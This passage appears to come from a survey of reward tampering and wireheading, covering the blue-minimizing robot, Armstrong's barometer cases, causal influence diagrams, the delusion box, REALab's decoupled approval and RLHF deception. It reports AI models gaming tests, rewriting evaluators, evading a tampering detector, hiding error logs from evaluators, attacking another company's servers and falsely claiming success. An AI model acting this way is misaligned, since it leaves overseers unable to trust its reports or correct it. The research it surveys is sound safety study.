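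For the wall, this means that today's viewers pick out a physical property, which the agent then has to produce. Vallentyne assumes that the fixed dispositions respond to attributes of the acts themselves. The argument also requires that "A or B or C" count as a single attribute and that attributes that necessarily occur together be identical. Philosophers with a stricter notion of an attribute can reject either claim. For the agent, it matters only which actions satisfy the wording, and (d) and (e) can still differ on that.

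They differ because many reflectances can look the same. Maund describes *metamers*, physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer in a certain light. If (e) names the reflectance curve of one tin of paint, a metameric paint fails, even if nobody today could tell the two apart in normal light. Under (d) either paint will do, and so will a covering of panels that glow blue. The designers could extend (e) to list everything that looks blue to today's viewers, but they would have to get the list right. With (d) they need no list, but the agent has to work out how today's viewers would respond.

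The difference between (c) and (d) also appears in work on AI that does not use the philosophers' vocabulary. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent that maximises the value people assign to their interactions with the environment. Write $h_d(z')$ for the history of person $d$'s interactions in a possible future $z'$. The two ways of scoring that future are

$$u_{d(z')}\big(h_d(z')\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_{d(z_x)}\big(h_d(z')\big).$$

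In the left-hand formula, the person living in the future $z'$ scores that future. Hibbard points out that people are part of the agent's environment, so the agent may be able to raise the score by altering them. In the right-hand formula, a model of the person at a separate, fixed history $z_x$ scores the same future, so changing the later person's standards no longer raises the score.

### The blue-minimizing robot

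The agent with the wall compares actions by their results. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that seems to have a goal but does not work this way. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera and averages the colour values of the pixels. When the blue component passes a threshold, it fires a laser at the matching part of the scene. An onlooker would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

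Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector every time. Giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module and teaching it how holograms work would not change what it does, because the code that aims the laser would stay the same.

In a second test, someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not try to stop them, and then it shoots at yellow objects. Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its designers may have had a goal, such as destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye, but the program contains only a rule for when to fire.

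By changing the medium, both tests distinguish machines that would behave identically in an ordinary room. A machine with the state-based objective "as few blue surfaces as possible" would take the lens off, because the lens spoils its aim. One with the report-based objective "as few blue pixels as possible" would try to keep the lens on wherever there was more blue than yellow. The robot has neither objective, because it doesn't remove the lens or try to keep it.

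The hologram test is harder to interpret. According to Alexander, a machine that really aimed to reduce the amount of blue would shoot the projector instead of the hologram, but this assumes that a hologram counts as blue. If blueness is a matter of how surfaces reflect light, the room contains no blue surface and the machine should do nothing.

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai proposed a version of the robot that does choose its actions by their results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. Dai asked what such a robot wants, given that the world is not a grid, which is a question about objectives defined over world states. Other commenters disagreed about what the robot would do. One said it could equally change its camera so that less blue appeared in the grid, unless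 its utility function required the grid to match reality. Another expected it to find a mirror and fire the laser into its own camera. A third thought it would minimise the blue cells in the world according to its current model.

The disagreement is about when the robot applies its utility function, which the phrase "assigns negative utility to blue cells" leaves open. If the robot scores the grid it expects its camera to produce later, breaking the camera scores very well. If it uses its present grid to predict the world and scores that prediction, breaking the camera doesn't help, because the predicted cells are still blue.

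### Barometers, domes and carbon dioxide

When a machine seizes control of its own reward signal, this is usually called *wireheading*. According to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, the word goes back to stories that Larry Niven wrote around 1970, in which people become addicted to direct electrical stimulation of the brain. AI researchers use the term in several senses. Everitt and Hutter report that it sometimes refers to tampering with the implemented reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts any interference with how rewards are computed or observed as wireheading.

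Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to find what the clear cases have in common. An AI that controls the weather gets a reward for increasing air pressure. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading:

- The AI rewrites its internal reward counter.
- It modifies the wire that feeds the counter.
- It threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire.
- It takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high.
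- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.

Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide does not seem to belong on the list because, although it would be a disaster, it really would raise atmospheric pressure.

Most of these cases fit the division into world, medium and perceiver. The counter, its wire and the threatened people belong to the perceiver, because they produce or complete the verdict. The barometers are part of the medium. The carbon dioxide case involves a change to the world. It fails for the same reason as the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, because in both cases the designers had named the wrong quantity.

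The domes are harder to classify. The air inside them is at high pressure and the barometers read it correctly, so in one sense the AI has changed the world and left the instruments alone. But the designers cared about the atmosphere, and the air next to a barometer mattered only as a sample of it. Given that goal, the air inside a dome is the last part of the medium, and the AI has cut it off from the atmosphere it was supposed to sample. If the goal had been to keep the barometers themselves under pressure, the same air would have been the world state. The boundary between world and medium therefore depends on what the designers want to measure.

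Armstrong's definition allows for this by leaving the channel unspecified. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does. *Narrow* means much smaller than the thing measured. A barometer and the air around it are tiny compared with the atmosphere, while the carbon dioxide works on the same scale as the goal.

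Armstrong prefers this definition to two other kinds. Some authors draw a causal diagram and define wireheading as a particular violation in it, such as changing a measured value without changing the quantity it is meant to measure. Armstrong thinks such definitions are correct for their own diagrams but miss other cases. The other kind counts any divergence between the true utility and a substitute as wireheading, which includes nearly every failure in which an agent pursues a proxy. For example, when teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores may stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Armstrong does not usually count this as wireheading, because teachers would drill skills and have pupils memorise facts anyway.

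Whether a channel is narrow is a matter of judgement. In the game CoastRunners, an agent learned to steer a boat in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. The same trick in a city-building game such as SimCity would be a better candidate for wireheading, because the score there is supposed to reflect many activities.

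The domes can also be used to argue that the definition must have borderline cases. One dome around the whole planet, filled with extra air, would not be wireheading. If the small domes grow and merge into that single dome, what began as clear wireheading gradually stops being wireheading. A commenter replied that this is not a real continuum, because an agent's best policy does not change smoothly with its utility function. An agent that wants high readings would build small domes, one that wants a high-pressure atmosphere would build a single huge one, and no reasonably simple utility function would lead to medium-sized domes.

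The comment is right that an agent has no reason to build a bigger dome than its objective requires. But the comment is about which actions agents would choose, while Armstrong is asking how to classify actions. A medium-sized dome would be hard to classify even if nobody ever built one. The comment's claim about simple utility functions is also doubtful, because "high pressure wherever people live" is a simple objective, and an agent with it might well put domes over cities.

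Another comment describes a hypothetical agent that wants high pressure near all barometers. It could put them all in a pressure dome, or destroy every barometer but one and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. The phrase "all barometers" has the same weakness as "whoever has normal vision at the time", because the agent can change what each phrase covers.

Another commenter questioned the point of separating wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, since the remedy in every case is a reward that matches the real goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues instead that wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

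The wall example supports the second view. Designers might write wording (e) into their plans but reward the agent according to an instrument's reading of the reflectance. Their specification would be excellent, but the agent could still earn the reward by forging the reading at a cost of 1, just as under wording (a).

### The inspector

An earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019), describes an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human presses a button. The human is supposed to press it if the AI seems to be behaving well, but the AI tricks the human into pressing it. If the human is a tester the developers invited, this is clearly wireheading. But suppose the human is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers just want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. Then the same software, behaving the same way, has done what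 its developers wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a desired goal.

The division into world, medium and perceiver is relative in the same way. In the tester's case, the human is a perceiver because the developers use the button to find out how the AI behaves. In the inspector's case, the developers aren't trying to find anything out, and the button press is itself the world state they want. Similarly, a film director may need a white wall to look blue in one shot. Wording (b) is then the real goal, with the camera as the viewer, and the filter at 2 units is a better solution than the paint at 10.

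For the government, though, something did go wrong with the inspector. It sent someone to find out whether the AI behaves well, so it still treats the button as a measurement. The AI manipulated that narrow channel so that it no longer measures anything, which, relative to the government's goal, is wireheading by Armstrong's own later definition. The developers got what they wanted because the AI defeated the government's measurement.

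## Changing the medium: sensors, tests and logs

The tinted filter, the domes over the barometers and the bucket in the tomato garden all changed the signal before it reached the judge, without changing the judge itself. An agent has a motive to make such a change only if the change can raise its reward. Everitt and Hutter look for that motive by drawing the agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that shows which variables affect which others and what the agent knows when it acts.

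### Causal influence diagrams

Each node in the diagram stands for a variable. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the rewards it tries to maximise, and round nodes are everything else, such as the state of the world at a given time. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

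An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases its reward. Because effects travel along the arrows, a variable $X$ can be the target of such a goal only if it lies on a directed path from an action to a reward:

$$A \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to R.$$

In the apricot task, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the sunrise or the floor, because neither lies on a directed path from its actions to the reward. The sunrise may affect the reward, since the observer sees the plate better in daylight, but the agent's actions don't affect the sunrise. The agent can scuff the floor, but the floor doesn't affect the reward.

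The rule can only exclude goals, because an arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. A reward program with a camera feed as its input might still return 1 whatever the picture shows. Everitt and Hutter therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

They add a second rule for variables that matter only as information. If every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Suppose a robot steers by a camera that the reward program never reads. The robot has a reason to wipe the lens but not to tape a picture over it, because the picture would only mislead the robot.

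### The path through the sensor

In the simplest model of a sensor, the observation is a fixed function of the world state. Everitt and Hutter let the function itself vary:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t).$$

The new variable $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant features of the world relate to the observation at time $t$. It covers such things as where the camera points and whether anything covers the lens. The reward function computes the reward from observations, so two paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward:

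$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

On the left-hand path the agent changes the world and the sensor registers the change. The right-hand path bypasses the world. Both paths can end in the same observation, and then the reward is the same too. The diagram therefore does not exclude tampering, and Everitt and Hutter claim that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. (A similar path runs through the reward program, if the agent can reach it.)

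If the reward depended directly on $S_2$, the variable $\Theta^O_2$ could affect reward only through the agent's later actions. By the second rule, the agent would then have a reason to keep its sensors accurate and no reason to falsify them.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the claim with a small grid that contains rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area. It observes only the four tiles above and to its right. The reward program receives the same four tiles and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The honest solution is to take one step up, walk right while pushing the diamond ahead, and stop.

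The grid also has a special tile that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to parts of a camera lens. Four fakes cover the whole view, and a fifth visit would clear them all. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal area, because the reward program then counts diamonds throughout the goal area, wherever the real one is.

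Whether this beats honest work depends on how long the agent has. Suppose that the honest route takes 4 steps and then pays 1 point per step, while the detour for the fakes takes 15 steps and then pays 4 points per step. Over $m$ steps, with $m$ at least 15, the two plans earn

$$m - 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4(m - 15).$$

The honest plan earns more up to $m = 18$ steps, and tampering earns more from 19 steps on. Over 100 steps, the honest plan earns 96 and tampering earns 340. With these invented numbers, designers who tested an optimal agent only in short episodes would see it deliver the diamond every time, but the same agent would tamper in longer ones.

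### A picture in front of the camera

The agent could also leave the lens alone and hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. If $S_t$ described the entire physical world, including the photograph, the function from $S_t$ to the observation would stay the same, so $\Theta^O_t$ would not change and the model would show no tampering.

That is why Everitt and Hutter's definition of tampering, which also covers the wax apricot, refers only to the task-relevant features of the world. Here, those features are the positions of the diamonds. The photograph is not one of them, so it belongs in $\Theta^O_t$ with the direction of the camera and the state of the lens.

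An engineer who inspected the camera for faults would find none, because the tampering is in how the picture relates to the diamonds. To detect the tampering, the engineer would have to know what the camera was there to measure.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider an agent with complete control over its inputs. They call any mechanism that gives an agent such control a *delusion box*. The world outside the box produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into what the agent receives:

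$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses the program $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would rewrite it. Their agents are idealised versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward as part of each observation. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least $P$. If it doesn't, it expects at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even on the generous assumption that it would earn perfect reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

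$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work must be more than 67% sure that the box exists before it switches. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. Raising the reward for honest work delays the switch, but prevents it only if that reward is the maximum possible.

The *goal-seeking agent* recognises success from its observations alone, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose real success takes 10 steps and the shortest run of observations that looks like success takes 3. The agent then uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility by predicting its next input correctly, so it programs the box to output something predictable.

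Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids constant use of the box. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and inputs it writes itself cannot teach it about the outside world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that this agent's utility function is too specialised to be a general solution for agents built for other purposes. It also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written in formal notation, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves mostly call them "arguments" for "statements". The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is the strongest, because that agent's utility depends only on its input.

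### Agents that need their own sensors

Some agents lose more information about the world than others when they use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward in each observation and leave the rest intact, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations they would use to see the world, so they no longer see it.

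Everitt and Hutter find the same cost in their diagram. When the agent and the reward function share a sensor, the observation also affects later rewards through the agent's own choices:

$$O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}.$$

An agent needs an accurate picture to choose well, so it has some reason to leave its sensor alone. If the reward function uses a separate camera that only the evaluators see, the agent loses no useful information by falsifying that camera's picture, so the overall incentive to tamper could be stronger.

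Sharing a sensor protects it only while the agent still needs the information. Ring and Orseau show this with a version of their model in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. An agent that blinds itself cannot see such threats coming. Ring and Orseau expect a goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal in the real environment or to find a safe state first and use the delusion box there. It might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. In a simplified case, they argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Such an agent has good reason to observe the world accurately, but it does not do the work its designers wanted.

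The fake diamonds are only slightly more reassuring. An agent with four fakes on its lens cannot see where it is going, but the grid is small and its walls do not move, so it can walk to the goal area from memory if it knows the way.

### Blocking a camera with a block

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy problem in which an agent gains by obstructing a camera. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an implementation. The world is a grid of 5 rows and 7 columns, with six blocks, a robot that can push blocks but not pull them, and a hole in the bottom right corner. The designers want exactly one block in the hole. Each block that goes in earns 1 point with probability 0.8. A camera monitors the bottom row, and the game ends when it detects that a block has gone in. If another block in the bottom row obstructs the view, the game continues.

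The robot starts directly above a block in the right-hand column and can push it into the hole in three moves, for an expected reward of 0.8. From the same starting point, it can instead push a different block into the bottom row in four moves and then push the other five blocks through the hole, for an expected reward of $5 \times 0.8 = 4$.

The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Within 3,000 actions it seemed to have learned to push a block into the hole, and by 30,000 actions to push a block into the bottom row first. The write-up says "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking", and it gives no count of how often the robot did this or how many blocks followed. A block can also end up in the bottom row by accident, so the experiment is weak evidence that the agent found the whole strategy. But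 the set-up shows that the strategy requires little understanding. An agent with no concept of a camera could find it through random moves and repeat it because it was rewarded.

### REALab: feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a more careful test, a 3D simulation in which an agent walks around and collects apples. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can touch. REALab instead stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the same space as the apples, and the agent reads its reward from that distance. If the agent bumps into a block or carries it away, the reading changes. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

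The program that writes the reward can read the agent's score from a similar physical store, which the agent can also disturb. That store is part of the medium because it carries a measurement to the judge, whereas the reward blocks carry the judge's finished report to the agent. Kumar and colleagues use both to represent any source of feedback that an agent can influence, including a user whose preferences it could shift.

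In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on a task with small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They also recorded the true score, which was hidden from all the agents that learned from the blocks.

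| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidents. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from failure to keep the blocks in order, and they recommend comparing both columns with such a baseline. The standard agent fails on both, as it went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples. The gap between 78% and 84% means little because the agent's tampering rate varied by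 20% between training runs.

The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It lowered the agent's reward and ended the episode when it judged tampering more likely than not. On a standard agent that had already finished training, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately by small amounts, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. The detector's accuracy on old tampering therefore did not predict how well it would detect tampering by an agent that gained by evading it.

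The approval agents learned from a supervisor's judgement of how good each action was overall, and they maximised only the next judgement. That removed any reason to walk across the room to the blocks. They still tampered when their route to an apple brought them next to one. *Decoupled approval* removes the remaining incentive by separating the action the agent takes from the action it asks about. The agent draws both from its policy independently, and it learns only about the one it asked about. If $k$ is that action, the agent receives

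$$\tilde d = \delta(s, k) + c,$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in situation $s$ and $c$ is the error that the action actually taken has caused. Suppose picking an apple deserves an approval of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but a push adds 100 to the reading. An agent that learns only about the actions it takes sees 1 for picking and 100 for pushing. Under decoupled approval, if the agent pushes a block one time in ten, the average error is 10 whichever action it asks about. Picking then averages 11 and pushing averages 10, so picking stays ahead.

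The proof assumes that tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. This assumption would fail if an agent persuaded its supervisor to approve of tampering specifically, and Uesato and colleagues say it excludes many realistic forms of corruption. Their supervisor was a network trained with access to the true reward, so its judgements were far more reliable than a person's might be.

### How often coding agents alter tests and scoring

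A coding agent often works in the same file system as the tests that measure its work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, uses the term *test-oracle tampering* for changes to whatever decides that code is correct, including the tests, their expected outputs and the settings that skip a test. It distinguishes this from *visible-test overfitting*, in which the agent writes code to fit the particular tests it can see. Overfitted code resembles the wax apricot because the tests are unaltered but pass code that only appears correct.

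Few published figures separate these behaviours. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Jonathan Gabor, Jayson Lynch and Jonathan Rosenfeld, has a detector for edits to test files alongside hidden tests, language-model judges and human review. Most evaluators count every kind of cheating together. As estimates of test alteration, their totals are inflated by other exploits and lowered by any cases the evaluators missed.

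*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes some of the clearest cases. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success. In another, it made the comparison between its answer and the correct one always come out equal. METR found altered tests or scoring, stolen answers or other exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in more than 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually contained an exploit.

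METR suggests that the RE-Bench rate was higher because the model could read the entire scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder. METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, its staff read every run in the task families where a suspiciously high score had turned out to be a hack, while on HCAST they relied on another model to flag runs for review. When METR compared the two methods on one set of runs, each missed hacks that the other found, so the true HCAST rate may well be higher than the measured one.

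Ignorance of the task explains these cases less well than it explains some failures in the gridworlds. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) reproduces the results. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use methods the designer had probably intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, but there is no sign that the instructions helped much.

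Figures for newer models come from Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, tested by METR | Attempts at any reward hack | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Any reward hack | 45.0% |
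| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Any reward hack | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, reviewed by Cursor | Retrieving a known solution | 63% of successful solutions |

None of these results measures how often models alter tests. In the MirrorCode runs, the model tried to obtain the grading rubric, and some attempts failed. On SWE-bench Pro, a retrieved solution may be correct code that rightly passes the tests, but the evaluator then wrongly infers that the model could have written it. The impossible problems have no honest solution, so they measure how often a model cheats when the only alternative is to fail, which is likely more often than in ordinary work.

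An instruction not to hack lowered the hacking rate on the impossible coding problems to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Instructions seem to work better on the newer model, but one comparison between two models is weak evidence of a trend.

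When one route is closed, agents often turn to another, as happened with the white wall. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The medium can also include another company's servers. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

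False reports also occur outside tests. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and for steps that weakened monitoring or review. It found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. A user who reads only the agent's closing message is using that message as the log of the work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover much more than behaviour involving tests and scoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so part of the drop could be because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

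Kumar and colleagues expected tampering to become more likely as agents grew more capable, unless designers removed the incentive. The evidence so far is mixed. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one developer's models were an exception in each. *SpecBench* (2026) found less cheating overall from more capable models, but it measures the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, so it mostly captures overfitting. In the worst tenth of cases, that gap grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the task's lines of code.

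Undetected cheating can distort a measurement of capability, as tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it published no percentage. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted every detected cheat as a failure, more than 270 hours when it counted the cheats as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those runs. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capability.

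## Changing the perceiver: reward programs, evaluators and users

An agent can also influence a verdict by changing the judge instead of the sensors, tests and logs the judge relies on. If the judge is a program, the agent may be able to rewrite it. If the judge is a person, the agent can mislead them about what happened or change what they believe or want more generally. A misled person would usually withdraw the verdict after learning the facts, but a person whose preferences have changed may know all the facts and stand by it.

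### Rewriting a reward program

Everitt and Hutter call the first of these *reward function tampering*. Their model separates the reward function that the designers intended from the one that actually runs, which can change over time:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_*).$$

The agent receives $R_t$, which the program computes using its parameters $\Theta^R_t$ at time $t$, but the designers want a high $R^*_t$. An agent that can change the parameters can influence its reward through the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, which does not pass through the state of the world.

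They illustrate this with another version of the grid of rocks and diamonds. This one contains a user and two tiles that store the reward parameters. If $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, the reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t D_t + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t K_t.$$

The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward program starts with the signs reversed. Visiting the user sets both parameters to their intended values, and stepping on a parameter's tile flips that parameter's sign. An optimal standard agent steps once on the diamond tile at the start, which makes both parameters +1, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, although the designers value that result at 0.

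An agent could also walk around the user and keep gathering rocks without ever touching the program. Everitt and Hutter count this as tampering too, because the designers were relying on the user to correct the mistake. As with the inspector's button, the two tiles are a reward program only because the designers use them that way.

In ordinary software, the separation between a task and its scoring program can fail unexpectedly. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and Everitt and Hutter point out that a capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

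*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) showed that language models can edit files that define their reward function. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that training did not use those files. The experiment therefore showed that models would make such edits, but not what happens to a model when the edits increase its reward.

Later work came closer to that second question. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In evaluations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, so its ordinary behavior gave little warning of this. The researchers meant the model to represent a training run in which nobody had worked to prevent cheating,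 so the result is little evidence about models whose developers did. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result, in which a model learned some exploits but carried little of that behavior over to other situations.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), by contrast, the model learns during training to replace the checks in a test function with print statements that always pass. This changes the medium but not the reward program.

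### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A human judge has no source code to edit, but often has incomplete information. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the AI is then trained to score higher on that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what this procedure teaches the AI when the evaluator sees only a log.

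In their model, the evaluator sees observations $o$, forms a belief about the sequence of events $s$ behind them, and tends to prefer whichever log suggests the better events:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[V(o) - V(o')]\big), \qquad V(o) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)].$$

Here $G(s)$ is how good the events really are by the evaluator's standards, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to those events after seeing $o$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in apparent value into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking log. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so if each sequence of events produces one fixed log $O(s)$, the method learns $G_{\text{obs}}(s) = V(O(s))$, which measures how good the events look.

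Suppose that an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, and that the attempt fails half the time. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that throws error messages away. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. With invented values, the cases look like this:

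| Event | Log | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | Success message | 8 | 8 |
| Installation fails openly | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Agent never tries | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

A hidden failure is worse than an open one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. On average, installing openly is worth 1.5 and hiding errors is worth only 1. To the evaluator, however, installing openly looks worth 1.5 and hiding errors looks worth 2.5, so training favours hiding them. A more suspicious evaluator would help only if an empty log looked worse to it than an error message. With these values, the evaluator would have to believe that the probability of an empty log concealing a failure is more than 5/6.

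The agent alters the log, so this also changes the medium. But it benefits the agent only because of how the evaluator fills in the missing information.

Lang and colleagues define an *overestimation error* and an *underestimation error* for each sequence of events:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. Hiding the errors meets this definition because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 1.5 to 2.5. The definition depends only on these two quantities, not on the agent's intentions.

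*Overjustification* is the opposite problem. A policy shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates its performance by less than they underestimate the reference policy's, but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with a supervisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the installer prints nothing on success. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 4, but the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 50% chance of meaning success. The installation then looks worth 2. If the agent switches on a long, detailed log, the evaluator's annoyance lowers the value by 1, but the result both is worth 3 and looks worth 3, so the agent learns to produce the long log.

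Their main theorem says that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training for appearances and training for real value lead to different policies. The proof takes a few lines. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real average value of a policy, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its apparent value, and put bars over the errors for their averages. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

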